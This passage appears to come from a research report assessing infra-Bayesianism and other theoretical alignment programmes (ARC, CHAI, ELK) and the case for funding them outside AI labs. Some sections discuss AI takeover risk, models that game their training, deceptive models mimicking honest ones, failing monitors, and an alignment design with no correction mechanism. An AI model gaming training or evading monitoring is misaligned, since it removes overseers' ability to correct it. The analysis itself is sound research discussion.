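In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds an average of 0.4 to regret, so 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls. The highest regret in the table for these worlds is 40, which suggests that each run lasted 100 rounds, so the agent seems to have spent nearly every round on the worse arm. It avoided the better arm because that arm might be trapped, so it never collected the evidence that could have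 shown the arm to be safe.

The experiment also doesn't test non-realizability, the problem that motivated the theory. The Bayesian agents' hypotheses included every world in the experiment, and the agents that failed had given the right hypothesis too little weight. A test of non-realizability would need a world that none of the agents could describe exactly.

Aryal and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their problems have no states, so an action never changes the situation that the agent faces next, and the sets of outcomes and hypotheses are small. Fourteen participants in SPAR, a programme in which newer researchers work with a mentor, wrote the paper with their mentor and presented it at a conference workshop. It shows that a program can carry out the infra-Bayesian calculations, but it gives little evidence of how the method would perform at the scale of a modern AI system.

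### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorems concern agents that have to learn which hypothesis is true. Let V* be the reward per round that the best policy could guarantee if the agent knew the true hypothesis but not what Murphy would do. Regret over T rounds is T × V* minus the agent's expected total reward. If regret grows more slowly than T, the agent's average expected reward approaches or exceeds V* as T grows.

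Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* gives the example of a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Residents of one district drive to the beach or the cinema. The average total number of trips is fixed but unknown, and the split between the two destinations depends on the weather, the films and the lights. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify the average total without specifying the split. Standard theory for random rewards doesn't apply here because a given setting of the lights has no fixed average result. Standard theory for adversarial rewards doesn't apply either, because there are infinitely many settings and a tiny change in one might abruptly change what drivers do.

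Kosoy proved that for a broad class of such problems, regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors and setting the constants to 1, regret after a million rounds would be at most about 1,000, or an average of a thousandth of a point per round. Regret grows only logarithmically if there is a clear enough gap between the predictions of different hypotheses.

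Her algorithm is pessimistic about Murphy but optimistic about which hypothesis is true. It keeps every hypothesis that fits the data, selects the one with the highest guaranteed reward, and plays the best arm under that hypothesis. If the arm delivers that reward, the agent has lost nothing. If it doesn't, the results are evidence against the hypothesis, and the algorithm narrows its list.

The result requires hypotheses that fix some average exactly, like the total number of trips. Kosoy proved that hypotheses can be much harder to learn if they only set a limit, such as "at least this many trips". In one family of examples, regret grows at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)), where N is the number of rounds and D is the number of dimensions. With 21 dimensions, this bound is N^0.9, which is hardly better than not learning at all.

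*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to a much wider range of problems. It defines a quantity that measures how much reward a learner may have to give up while several hypotheses still look alike. How quickly this quantity shrinks as the learner's estimates improve largely determines whether the learner can succeed. To make those estimates, the paper's algorithm simulates a betting market with one bettor for each hypothesis. If the market's forecasts kept conflicting with a true hypothesis, that hypothesis's bettor would keep winning. The total wealth is fixed, so the bettor can't keep winning forever, and the forecasts must eventually become consistent with every true hypothesis.

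For the bandits in Kosoy's earlier paper, the new bound grows in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis space rather than its square. It also covers reinforcement learning in episodes, where actions change the agent's situation. With S states, A actions and T episodes of length H, regret is at most about H√(S³AT). The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Ignoring factors other than T, the bound for a million episodes would be 1,000 instead of 10,000.

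Neither paper provided an algorithm that runs in a reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak found one in October 2026 for a special case in which the possible arms and outcomes each form a ball. Their first version plays an arm for a block of n rounds and averages the results. Over T rounds, there are at most T/n blocks that yield no new information, and each adds about √n to the regret. A block that yields new information can add n, but there are only about log n of these. The total regret is roughly n + T/√n, which is smallest when n is about T^(2/3). They reduced it to about √T by ending a block as soon as the results look wrong, an improvement that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found using their notes.

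They also proved that small changes make the problem NP-hard, so no fast algorithm exists unless a standard conjecture in computer science is false. One such change replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape that represents all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. This is a serious limit because finite lists are common in practice. In some problems, learning is hard even when the best arm is easy to find once the true hypothesis is known.

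*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies prediction with hypotheses that contain no probabilities. The learner names a set of possible next observations. It makes a mistake if the actual observation isn't in the set, or if the set includes something that the true hypothesis rules out. For example, a Python file that begins "2=" must continue with another "=", but several characters can follow "2==". Kosoy proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, the number of mistakes over N rounds always either stays below a constant, grows as √N, or equals N, depending on the hypotheses.

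All these theorems still assume that at least one hypothesis on the list is true. This assumption is much easier to satisfy than the Bayesian version, because an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be true without describing everything. If every hypothesis is false, the guarantees don't apply.

### How much of this is new

Sets of probabilities are an old idea, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains. Economists showed in 1989 that choosing the option with the best worst case follows from natural axioms about preferences. Engineers and computer scientists have also long studied robust Markov decision processes, in which an adversary chooses from a set of possible consequences each time the agent acts.

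Most research on learning in those processes assumes that the agent trains in a simulator that differs from reality only by a limited amount. Appel and Kosoy's agent learns from the real environment and has to discover which sets of consequences are possible. This is an advance, although others had already studied learners in two-player games and measured their regret against a guaranteed value.

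The offset, its update rule and the treatment of environments that respond to an agent's policy are more distinctive. But the regret theorems need only plain sets of distributions, without offsets, because each round or episode starts afresh. Infra-Bayesianism therefore has its best guarantees where it is closest to earlier work.

### Is planning for the worst case too cautious?

An infra-Bayesian agent considers only the worst case that its hypothesis allows. If it prepared for every conceivable disaster, it would never do anything. A more specific hypothesis allows fewer possibilities. In the traffic example, Murphy can send everyone to the beach but can't double the number of drivers.

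Appel and Kosoy also point out that several hypotheses can be true at once, and that an agent with low regret on all of them will earn at least about as much as the most favourable one guarantees. Suppose the first arm in the interval example pays 0.7 every round. It is then true both that the arm pays at least 0.3 and that it pays at least 0.65. If both hypotheses are on the list, a low-regret agent will end up earning about 0.65 or more per round. The agent that Aryal and colleagues tested kept to the second arm because its only hypotheses were the wide intervals.

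This is a good answer when the agent can recover from its mistakes. The algorithms with low regret are optimistic about which hypothesis is true, so in the trap experiment they would try the arm with the higher reward until the evidence counted against it. That would avoid most of the losses in safe worlds but cause some catastrophes in risky ones. When a single mistake is irreversible, an agent can't learn this way, and its designers have to decide in advance how much reward to give up for safety.

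Some of the caution is also unavoidable. Kosoy and Appel accept a lower target because a learner can reach it. A more ambitious target would be the reward of the best fixed policy in hindsight, given what the environment actually did. Earlier researchers had proved that, for some robust decision processes, any learner's regret against that target grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

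## Has infra-Bayesianism been used outside its own small group?

One British public body has helped pay for work on infra-Bayesianism, and another lists several of its open problems among the research questions it wants answered. Students and academic learning theorists have also engaged with it, but there is no public sign that a frontier lab has used it. A lab would find little to use so far, because the theory is one part of a much larger plan that is mostly unfinished.

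### The learning-theoretic agenda

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) sets out this plan. It aims for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents that researchers could use to prove that a particular AI design is aligned. Kosoy compares such proofs to those in cryptography. A proof that a protocol is secure doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password, but engineers can use it to identify the assumptions they need to check.

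The agenda starts from AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives simpler programs a higher prior probability, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, and Kosoy lists five problems that a better theory has to solve:

- Real agents have limited computing power.
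- An agent needs some guarantee of doing well in the world it actually inhabits, whereas AIXI only does well on average over many possible worlds.
- An agent may care about things it never observes, such as how many people have malaria.
- AIXI judges a hypothesis by how simply it describes the agent's own observations. Physicists look for simple laws about particles and fields, and those laws would be horribly complicated if they had to describe the light falling on one person's retina.
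- The theory has to recognise agents that aren't ideal, such as humans, and work out what they want.

Infra-Bayesianism mainly addresses non-realizability, which is only one obstacle to guaranteeing good results in the real world. Another is traps, meaning irreversible mistakes. A third is that some facts are slow to learn even though they contain little information, so no theory can guarantee that an agent will learn quickly whenever there is little to learn. For example, if a terminal gives a reward only for the right 20-bit password, an agent that can only guess among the roughly one million possibilities needs about half a million attempts on average.

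According to Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding request, her group CORAL now has three main interests. One is compositional learning, or how a learner can exploit the fact that the world is made of parts. Thirty on-off switches can be set in about a billion ways, but a learner that can treat each switch separately has only 30 things to study. Kosoy hopes this work will explain why deep learning generalises as well as it does, or else produce rival algorithms with guarantees. She describes her paper on ambiguous online learning as her first rigorous work in the area.

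CORAL also studies metacognitive agents, which can run programs and learn from the output as well as act in the outside world. This could help agents avoid traps, because running a program rarely does irreversible harm. For example, an agent could simulate a lorry crossing a weak bridge before sending a real one. CORAL's remaining interest is how several learners can do well together.

### Physicalist Superimitation

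Kosoy's own candidate for an alignment method is Physicalist Superimitation, which she has since renamed Computational Superimitation. The AI would treat its user as a program, infer the program's goal, and pursue that goal better than the user can, for instance because it has faster computers. In principle, it would go through these steps for every hypothesis about the universe:

1. Find all the agents. An extension of the theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism should determine which computations a universe is running, and a separate measure scores how much each one behaves like an agent.
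2. Identify the user. When the AI starts up, the user reads everything it writes and it watches the user through a camera, so the two affect each other more directly than the AI and any other agent do. If no agent fits this description, or several do, the AI discards the hypothesis.
3. Infer the user's goal. The AI considers only the user as they were before it began to influence them, so it gains nothing by changing what they want.

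The AI then chooses the policy that best achieves the user's goal, on average over the remaining hypotheses.

Measuring agency is difficult because any behaviour is optimal for the goal of behaving in exactly that way. Kosoy therefore penalises complicated goals. Suppose a chess player's strategy takes 1,000 bits to describe. The goal "play exactly this strategy" also takes about 1,000 bits, so it explains nothing. If "win at chess" takes 100 bits and accounts for most of the same moves, it is a much better explanation, and the player scores highly as an agent.

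The inferred goal also has to be the right one. Kosoy conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour largely determines its goal. Her first formal version of the conjecture was false, but she thinks other versions might be true.

An AI with the right goal could still do something terrible if it believed something strange, such as that it lived in a simulation whose creators would punish it for helping people. Kosoy therefore counts an AI as aligned only if it pursues the user's goal starting from the user's beliefs. Her case that the protocol would achieve this rests on another conjecture, that two infra-Bayesian physicalist agents will end up with similar beliefs if they live in the same universe, start with similar beliefs and share most of their evidence. She has stated this conjecture only informally, and it's unclear whether humans are agents of this kind.

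The physicalist theory originally had another problem, which Kosoy called by far its biggest. The theory could not represent a preference against running a computation, so an AI built on it would ignore a user's wish that nobody simulate a suffering person. Matolcsi criticized this feature in 2023, before he joined ARC, in a post listed in the *Infra-Bayesianism* index on the online forum LessWrong. Kosoy now believes that she and her colleagues have a satisfactory solution.

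Even if all the conjectures were proved, someone would have to find an efficient algorithm that approximates these steps. Kosoy expects to move from an informal description to a toy model, and then to a model that people could conceivably build if all other AI development stopped for 100 years. The protocol would be practical only after further work. In 2023 it was still at the informal stage.

The protocol puts no limits on what the AI may know or do, and Kosoy is pessimistic about approaches that try to keep an AI open to correction. If the AI identified the wrong user or inferred the wrong goal, nothing else in the design would stop it. Carey's criticism of assistance games also applies here, because the protection depends on the assumptions being right. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy accepts that she would need to know in advance that the AI was aligned. Her evidence would be a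 detailed mathematical theory whose assumptions had been tested against computational experiments and findings from other sciences.

### ARIA and guaranteed safe AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded Kosoy's project Learning-Theoretic AI Safety, one of 22 theory projects in *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million ARIA programme to help AI agents model and verify critical systems. The programme belongs to a family of proposals called guaranteed safe AI, in which an AI may act only with a proof that its actions meet a safety specification, given a mathematical model of the world.

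The theory projects were to design the languages for writing those models, specifications and proofs. Infra-Bayesianism is a natural candidate because a world model has to include some facts that nobody can assign a probability to. LessWrong's index also lists a 2023 explanation of the alignment plan of David "davidad" Dalrymple, who went on to launch Safeguarded AI. ARIA names imprecise probability, the broader field that includes infra-Bayesianism, among the expertise it brought together. These links make the theory relevant to the programme, but they don't show that any of ARIA's tools use Kosoy's results.

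ARIA now marks her project as closed. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because six of the other 21 theory projects have closed too. The programme has also shifted towards cybersecurity under a new director, but ARIA said the change of director didn't affect its theory researchers' contracts or funding.

### Research questions at the UK AI Security Institute

The clearest case of an outside group adopting problems from this research is another government body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). *Learning Theory*, part of AISI's research agenda, cites Kosoy's work in several questions. AISI asks for an algorithm that can cope with traps even when the true environment is not among its hypotheses, and suggests password-guessing games as the test. It also asks when an AI could learn a goal that depends on things it never observes.

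Some of AISI's questions go further than Kosoy's own papers by applying her ideas to existing neural networks. Her work on ambiguous online learning includes a measure of how hard a set of hypotheses is to learn, and AISI asks whether this measure can predict how well a network resists jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its safety training. AISI also asks whether her mathematics for agents that are copies of each other could reveal when two parts of one model have begun to treat each other as agents with private goals.

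AI companies help pay for AISI's grants. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, its Alignment Project has raised £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also backers. This is very weak evidence that the companies care about Kosoy's questions, because the grants cover many fields, from economics to cognitive science. None of the three projects AISI describes in the announcement is about infra-Bayesianism.

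### Academics and students

The Conference on Learning Theory, a leading academic venue for this kind of mathematics, included Kosoy's paper on ambiguous online learning in its 2026 proceedings. Specialists outside the alignment field therefore thought the results worth publishing, but they weren't judging whether the results would help align an AI.

Several students have extended the theory through MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Hanna Gabor wrote about infra-Bayesian haggling, an approach to bargaining between agents. Kosoy later called it the most promising direction for her multi-agent work. Ali Cataltepe worked on how to account for computing time in one of Kosoy's proposed languages for describing hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues also developed their proof-of-concept agent through a mentoring programme.

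### CORAL's money and staff

CORAL consists of Kosoy and Appel. In the funding request, Kosoy reported spending about $400,000 in the previous year. The money came from ARIA, MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a donor lottery managed by Effective Ventures. MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund paid Kosoy directly. She asked for about a year's funding for a third researcher, but the request raised nothing.

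In February 2025 Kosoy proposed, in *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, to mentor two to four people that summer. Applicants needed experience proving original theorems and had to pass a mathematics test. She later cancelled the programme for lack of funding, but she had already described interest as modest and asked people what had put them off.

Kosoy believes more researchers would help her agenda considerably. When Nate Soares of MIRI argued that adding people to an alignment programme doesn't speed it up much, she replied that hers has many well-defined problems that people could work on in parallel. In a later review of her 2023 overview, she still thought progress was limited mainly by the number of competent researchers. *Theory*, part of Shallow Review's survey of the field, lists six papers for the agenda and five for heuristic explanations.

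### Criticisms of the programme

Few people can judge this work, so a company that wanted an independent opinion would have few experts to choose from. LessWrong's index includes at least eight attempts to explain infra-Bayesianism to newcomers, a job advert for someone to help communicate it, and a $500 contest to explain it in the language of game theory. Among outsiders, Matolcsi wrote a long, mostly critical review in 2023, and Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, published an assessment of Kosoy's approach in 2021 and later commented on a draft of her overview.

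Kosoy considers a different objection more serious. In April 2026, when she introduced *Stringological sequence prediction I*, she called the gap between theory and practical algorithms the most serious criticism of her agenda. The paper is a first attempt to narrow that gap. It gives fast algorithms for predicting highly repetitive sequences and limits on the number of mistakes they make, which depend on how compactly a sequence can be built up. For example, 1,024 copies of "01" contain 2,048 symbols but can be built by writing "01" once and doubling the result ten times.

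This is progress on computing limits, the first of the agenda's five problems. But predicting a sequence is much easier than acting in the world, where the agent's choices change what happens next. The paper also doesn't show that the method can compete with a neural network on ordinary data such as text.

Another researcher raised this last point with Kosoy in a 2025 online discussion. They doubted that agents with explicit hypotheses would soon compete with large neural networks at tasks like predicting language. If infra-Bayesianism did influence such networks, they expected it to be through a change in training that made an agent more cautious when uncertain, in which case most of the theorems would no longer apply.

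Kosoy answered that she doesn't see safer language-model agents as a viable route to aligned AI. She thinks researchers need a theory of agents before they can say with confidence which methods will work, much as engineers use information theory to design communication systems. She also thought it more likely than not that there were over 15 years left to develop that theory. Her answer fails if there is far less time, and she conceded that no method was likely to reduce the risk much within two years.

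A reviewer of Kosoy's 2023 overview suggested that work on her agenda could go faster if companies automate alignment research, because the AI systems doing the research will need well-posed problems and the agenda has a long list of them. GPT-6 Astra's improvement to the bandit algorithm of Kosoy and Pathak is a small example of how this might work. Automation would ease the shortage of mathematicians, though people would still have to judge whether the theorems describe real AI systems.

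### Unready or rejected?

On the available evidence, no frontier lab has adopted infra-Bayesianism at any of the three grades. AISI's questions count as problem uptake, but by a government. Matolcsi, who knew the theory well, moved to ARC, another theory group, and no infra-Bayesianism researcher is known to have brought the theory to a lab. Kosoy's request for a third researcher included a question about her team's track record. She cited only their research, though the answer would have been a good place to mention interest from a company.

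The main reason AI labs haven't adopted infra-Bayesianism is probably that the theory isn't ready. In 2018, DeepMind's researchers had a complete definition of an assistance game to evaluate, and they explained why they preferred another method. No lab is known to have made a similar case against infra-Bayesianism. Its alignment protocol is still informal and its only working agent handles toy problems, so labs have had no complete method to accept or reject.

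Kosoy gives deep learning theory a low priority, partly because breakthroughs there could make AI more capable. Because she thought the ideas might be dangerous if they spread, she also declined to publicly discuss rough practical versions of infra-Bayesianism, which are the versions a lab could most easily try.

Labs might still resist a finished theory. A lab could add a more cautious training objective to its existing models, but to use Physicalist Superimitation it would have to build a different kind of AI and trust that AI without a separate way to correct it. Microsoft's draft code would rule out such an AI because it requires models to accept shutdown.

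## Does the division-of-labour argument justify each programme?

Frontier labs use little of this theory, and some funders would treat that as a reason to pay for it. Labs have the models, data and computers to improve their current methods, so outside money adds little there. It could instead fund work that no lab has a reason to do and that would matter most if those methods stopped working. On this view, a programme can be worth funding even if no lab uses its theory today. But the argument justifies a programme only if its theory would help if the labs' methods failed.

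### Who makes the argument

Berger and Oehlsen make the economic part of the case in *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, an essay on Coefficient Giving's reasoning. They call the reduction of catastrophic AI risk a public good, because everyone benefits and no company can charge for most of the benefit. Suppose a piece of research costs $10 million and is worth $1 billion to the world, but the company that does it would capture only $5 million of that. The company would lose $5 million by doing research worth a hundred times its cost. Competition makes this worse, because a company that slows down to be careful may lose customers to one that doesn't.

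This reasoning applies to all safety research, including experiments on existing models. To favour theory, a funder also has to believe that labs neglect it more than other safety work. Coefficient Giving's general strategy is compatible with that belief, because the organisation deliberately supports experts who disagree with it and with each other, as Berger and Oehlsen explain in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*.

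There is some evidence that labs neglect theory. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about better ways of using human feedback, which also makes products more useful. Only two were about "safety by design", which includes formal proofs of how a system will behave. Delaney and colleagues didn't expect companies' incentives to do such work to grow much, and thought it might progress slowly without outside funding. ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* likewise argues that labs prefer safety solutions that help their finances, though ARM Fund has an interest in saying so.

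Forecasts of what labs will neglect can go out of date quickly. Delaney and colleagues also predicted that labs would neglect research on models deliberately trained to misbehave, which researchers use to test safety methods. They had found one paper on the subject, but Anthropic has since released a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours.

OpenAI made the division-of-labour argument itself in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a $7.5 million grant to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. OpenAI says labs are well placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, while outside researchers can explore theoretical ideas that may not fit a lab's plans. It wants some of this research to be useful "even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale" as expected. The grant complicates the claim that labs won't pay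 for theory, but OpenAI doesn't choose the projects, so the grant is little evidence for or against any one theory.

UK AISI, which runs the fund, thinks today's methods for training and controlling AI are probably insufficient for future systems. Its *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says the institute deliberately chose areas that AI safety researchers underrate. This is a stricter test than neglect by labs, because it also takes into account what outside researchers are already doing. Public money can make a large difference here. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, spent only about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024.

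ARIA used the same reasoning when it cancelled its plan to fund a team to develop AI that could work with the mathematical tools of its Safeguarded AI programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that he now expected many of these abilities to arrive soon anyway. ARIA decided to expand its work on the tools instead.

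### Five conditions

The argument justifies a programme only if five conditions hold:

1. Labs wouldn't do the work anyway.
2. The work would still help if the labs' own methods failed.
3. Researchers can do it without a lab's models and computing power.
4. Labs could receive a result in time to use it.
5. Funders can judge progress without waiting for a lab to adopt anything.

If each condition were 70% likely and independent, there would be a 17% chance that all five held. A funder might still accept those odds if success were valuable enough, which is roughly how Christiano defends ARC.

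### Christiano's estimates for ARC

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He means that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. Much current research tries to influence what models learn from training. He thinks these methods could all fail together if capable models learn to game their training however developers set it up. Monitoring could also fail once people can't recognise a malicious action even when someone points it out.

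After a breakdown, developers might hold back dangerous AI for months or years, but emergencies would take up much of that time. Christiano therefore wants some researchers to work on a replacement now. He thinks ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

He doesn't show how he reached this figure, but these inputs would produce it:

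| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Existing methods break down | 25% | Middle of Christiano's range |
| A breakdown leads to a takeover | 40% | Assumed |
| ARC achieves its most ambitious goals | 10% | Christiano's estimate |
| ARC's success would prevent that takeover | 80% | Assumed |
| The success depends on ARC working now | 50% | Assumed |

Multiplying these figures gives 0.4%, the difference between 20% and 19.6%. Halving any one of them halves the benefit, to 0.2 percentage points. If ARC's chance of success were 5% and the chance of a breakdown 12.5%, the benefit would be 0.1 points. One commenter told Christiano that none of the alignment techniques companies now use has a chance of scaling further, which implies a higher chance of a breakdown. If that chance were 75%, the benefit would be 1.2 points.

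Christiano also thinks that if ARC's bet fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months. Finding out early would mainly save money. Suppose a funder plans to pay for three years, ARC has a 10% chance of success, and half of all failures become clear after one year, at which point the funder stops paying. The funder then pays for 2.1 years on average. If only a quarter of failures became clear that early, the average would be 2.55 years, about a fifth more.

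ARC is a small organisation, so a benefit of 0.4 points may be more significant than it sounds. If fifty independent projects each removed a fiftieth of the remaining risk, together they would reduce it from 20% to about 7%. Still, these are Christiano's guesses about his own organisation, in a post that also advertised its vacancies, so a funder might reasonably use lower ones.

### Failure through poor implementation

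Existing methods might be good enough in principle and still fail because companies apply them badly. Christiano calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. He thinks such a failure is fairly likely and that a technical person should by default try to make it less likely.

In the example above, breakdowns account for 10 percentage points of the 20% risk. Suppose the other 10 points come from poor implementation. A project that prevented one in 25 of those failures would also cut the risk by 0.4 points, without needing a new theory. Better monitoring of the agents that companies already run might achieve that.

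This objection also weakens the division-of-labour argument, which depends on labs looking after their own methods. If labs are likely to apply those methods badly, outside funders have a reason to pay for work on them too. But outsiders can't easily fix a lab's monitoring, because they need access to its systems, whereas they can work on theory without anyone's permission.

The numbers therefore support a small theoretical effort alongside a much larger practical one. Christiano similarly thinks that the large majority of alignment work should build scientific understanding, and that it is also worth spending a bit of effort on the most promising new methods.

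### Assistance games and the demand for good assistants

Companies that sell AI assistants already have a commercial reason to do part of CHAI's work, such as studying when an assistant should ask a question. Berger and Oehlsen point out that safety can make a technology more useful, as it has with self-driving cars. Delaney and colleagues make a similar point about RLHF, which began as a safety technique and turned out to make models more helpful. Outside funders would therefore add little by paying for a slightly better assistant.

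There is less demand for research on what happens when the AI's model of its user is wrong, or when the AI and the user have different information. A company that measured only customer satisfaction might never notice the loss of deference that Garber and colleagues described. Labs want their models to accept correction, but have shown little interest in why an AI might have an incentive to accept it. This research is the part of the programme that most needs outside funding.

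It is less clear that assistance games would help if the labs' methods broke down. In the version that Laidlaw and colleagues propose for chatbots, developers would train one language model and have another judge its work. If capable models learn to game other training processes, they could learn to game this one too. An assistance game specifies a better objective, but developers would still need a reliable way to make a model adopt it.

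The remaining conditions are easier to meet. Universities have the resources for the proofs and the Minecraft experiments, although a serious test on chatbots would need data on real users, which labs have. A lab could probably try simulated users within its existing training system, so handing over a good result wouldn't take long. Funders can judge progress by experiment. For example, researchers could give an AI a wrong idea of what its user wants and count how often the user corrects it.

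### ELK after labs took up the problem

Labs already study how well methods for eliciting latent knowledge perform on average. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that 20 to 40 people work full-time on extracting latent knowledge, and listed Anthropic among the funders. The estimate is rough because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each topic. Even so, a philanthropist who paid for another probe, or another test with planted secrets, would largely duplicate work that a lab might fund.

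Labs have left out ARC's demand for a method that works however a model reasons. This is the part of ARC's programme that would matter most if ordinary methods failed, because a model that reports what people would believe can pass ordinary tests. Researchers can work on it on paper, without large computers. ARC also limits how much extra computation a solution may need, so labs could use one in practice.

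However, nobody has one, and in 2021 Christiano was unsure whether one exists. Progress is also hard to measure. A counterexample shows that a proposal fails, but ten failed proposals don't show whether the eleventh is any closer to working. ARC partly addressed this by awarding prizes for ideas it had already seen, though it also judged them itself.

ARC now pursues the worst-case problem mainly through heuristic arguments, so a funder who wanted to support the neglected part of ELK would mostly be funding research on them.

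### Heuristic arguments before they reach large models

No lab has said it works on heuristic arguments, although the most ambitious interpretability research overlaps with that work. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says ARC's methods would probably work even if every competitive way of training produced models that game their training. Ordinary training scores what a model does, so a deceptive model can copy an honest one and get the same score. ARC wants to score how the model would behave in situations that developers can't create in the lab. If that is possible, ARC's methods wouldn't fail for the same reason as the labs' methods.

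Open Philanthropy (2025) endorsed part of this agenda in a guide to 21 research areas it wanted to fund. It named estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internals as a favourite topic for people with strong theoretical backgrounds. It was less interested in better sampling methods, because they may never find a behaviour that depends on a complicated set of conditions. It also suggested testing estimation methods on events just common enough for researchers to check the answers by brute force.

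Such checks let a funder judge the work without any lab's involvement, and ARC has also put its work to other public tests. It predicted that the best algorithms would avoid sampling, and this prediction did badly in the public results of Phase 1 of its own contest. The AlgZoo networks are another test, since ARC has said in advance what would count as explaining them.

Computing power will become a problem later, because ARC's full plan needs access to a model's training. Only a lab could provide that access for a frontier model, so ARC would have to persuade one to grant it before showing that the method works at that scale.

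A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that compact explanations of how models think might also help people build more efficient ones. If so, labs would have a commercial reason to adopt the method, but a safety project would have sped up AI. Christiano's 10% estimate already accounts for timing, because he means success before broadly superhuman AI makes ARC's own researchers obsolete.

### Infra-Bayesianism and the time it needs

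Labs aren't working on infra-Bayesianism, and its researchers need neither frontier models nor large computers. CORAL is also cheap, at about $400,000 a year. If the labs' methods failed, a general theory of agents could help researchers design a replacement, provided several unproved conjectures are true.

Having enough time is the hardest condition to meet, because Kosoy's alignment protocol is still several stages from anything a company could build. Kosoy thought more than 15 years probably remained.

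Christiano expects a breakdown of existing methods to leave months or years to respond. He thinks that delaying uncontrollable AI by four years would be very challenging, and probably would not happen, even after dramatic evidence of danger. Infra-Bayesianism would almost certainly come too late on his view but might not on Kosoy's, so a funder's opinion of the programme should depend heavily on how much time they think is left.

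Smaller results could reach labs sooner. AISI has raised the possibility that Kosoy's measure of learning difficulty might predict resistance to jailbreaks. If it does, a lab could use the measure without the rest of the theory. But that would only modestly improve existing methods, and the reason to fund this programme is that it might help if those methods failed.

Funders would also find it hard to tell whether the work was succeeding. Referees can check that a theorem is correct and new, but that doesn't show whether it brings a method for aligning AI any closer. When Kosoy requested money to hire a third researcher, she gave the goals as finding and training that person and producing papers with them. She listed ways the project might fail, such as hiring someone who wasn't skilled enough or choosing a research direction that didn't work, but none was a result that would count against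 the agenda as a whole.

Open Philanthropy set a high bar for foundational research on agency, a category that probably includes much of Kosoy's work. It said the topic had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability" and admitted it might lack the expertise to recognise useful proposals. It preferred projects that connect with experiments, and infra-Bayesianism has only recently begun to do that.

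The table sets out how far each line of work meets the five conditions.

| Condition | Assistance games | ELK | Heuristic arguments | Infra-Bayesianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs wouldn't do it anyway | Partly: they want helpful assistants but may neglect errors in the AI's model of the user | Only for the worst-case part | Yes | Yes |
| Useful if labs' methods fail | Doubtful, since it relies on similar training | Yes, if a solution exists | Yes, if an algorithm can find the explanations | Perhaps, if its conjectures are true |
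| Possible without lab resources | Yes for theory and small games, no for chatbots | Yes for the worst-case part | Yes, until it reaches large models | Yes |
| Ready in time | Plausible | Unclear, as there is no method yet | About 10%, on Christiano's estimate | Unlikely without a long delay to AI |
| Progress visible without adoption | Yes, in experiments | Failures are clear, progress isn't | Yes, in public tests | Theorems are clear, progress towards alignment isn't |

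### Does the argument excuse any unused theory?

The division-of-labour argument is right that a lack of adoption is only weak evidence against a theory. Suppose that at an early stage labs adopt 10% of useful theories and 2% of useless ones. A funder who starts out thinking a theory is 50% likely to be useful should lower that to 48% on learning that no lab has adopted it. But the argument gives no positive reason to think the theory is useful, because a theorist whose work nobody uses can always say that labs lack the incentive and that the work will matter later, even if the theory is worthless. A funder needs other evidence that the theory is useful.

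Funders count adoption as a success when it happens. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists successes of past grants, including two sets of tests that evaluators now run on frontier models before release, and research on controlling untrustworthy AI, which the UK AI Security Institute has since taken up. It would be too convenient for a funder to count adoption as success but treat its absence as irrelevant, unless the funder had said beforehand what else would count as success.

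Milestones set in advance are a good answer to this objection. UK AISI normally pays Alignment Project grants monthly in arrears, and only if researchers report on their milestones. It also funded only 60 of the more than 800 applications to its first round, after assessing their feasibility and how far others could act on the results, among other things. Open Philanthropy required theorists to check that real neural networks don't commonly violate their assumptions. For entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, it was willing to consider planning grants of three or six months before funding a full project.

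A milestone helps only if the researchers could miss it and the funder would then reconsider. For ARC, the milestone could be a mechanistic estimate of the 432-weight AlgZoo network's accuracy that competes with sampling by August 2027, a year after Christiano's return. For infra-Bayesianism, it could be an agent that beats good Bayesian agents in a world that none of them can describe exactly.

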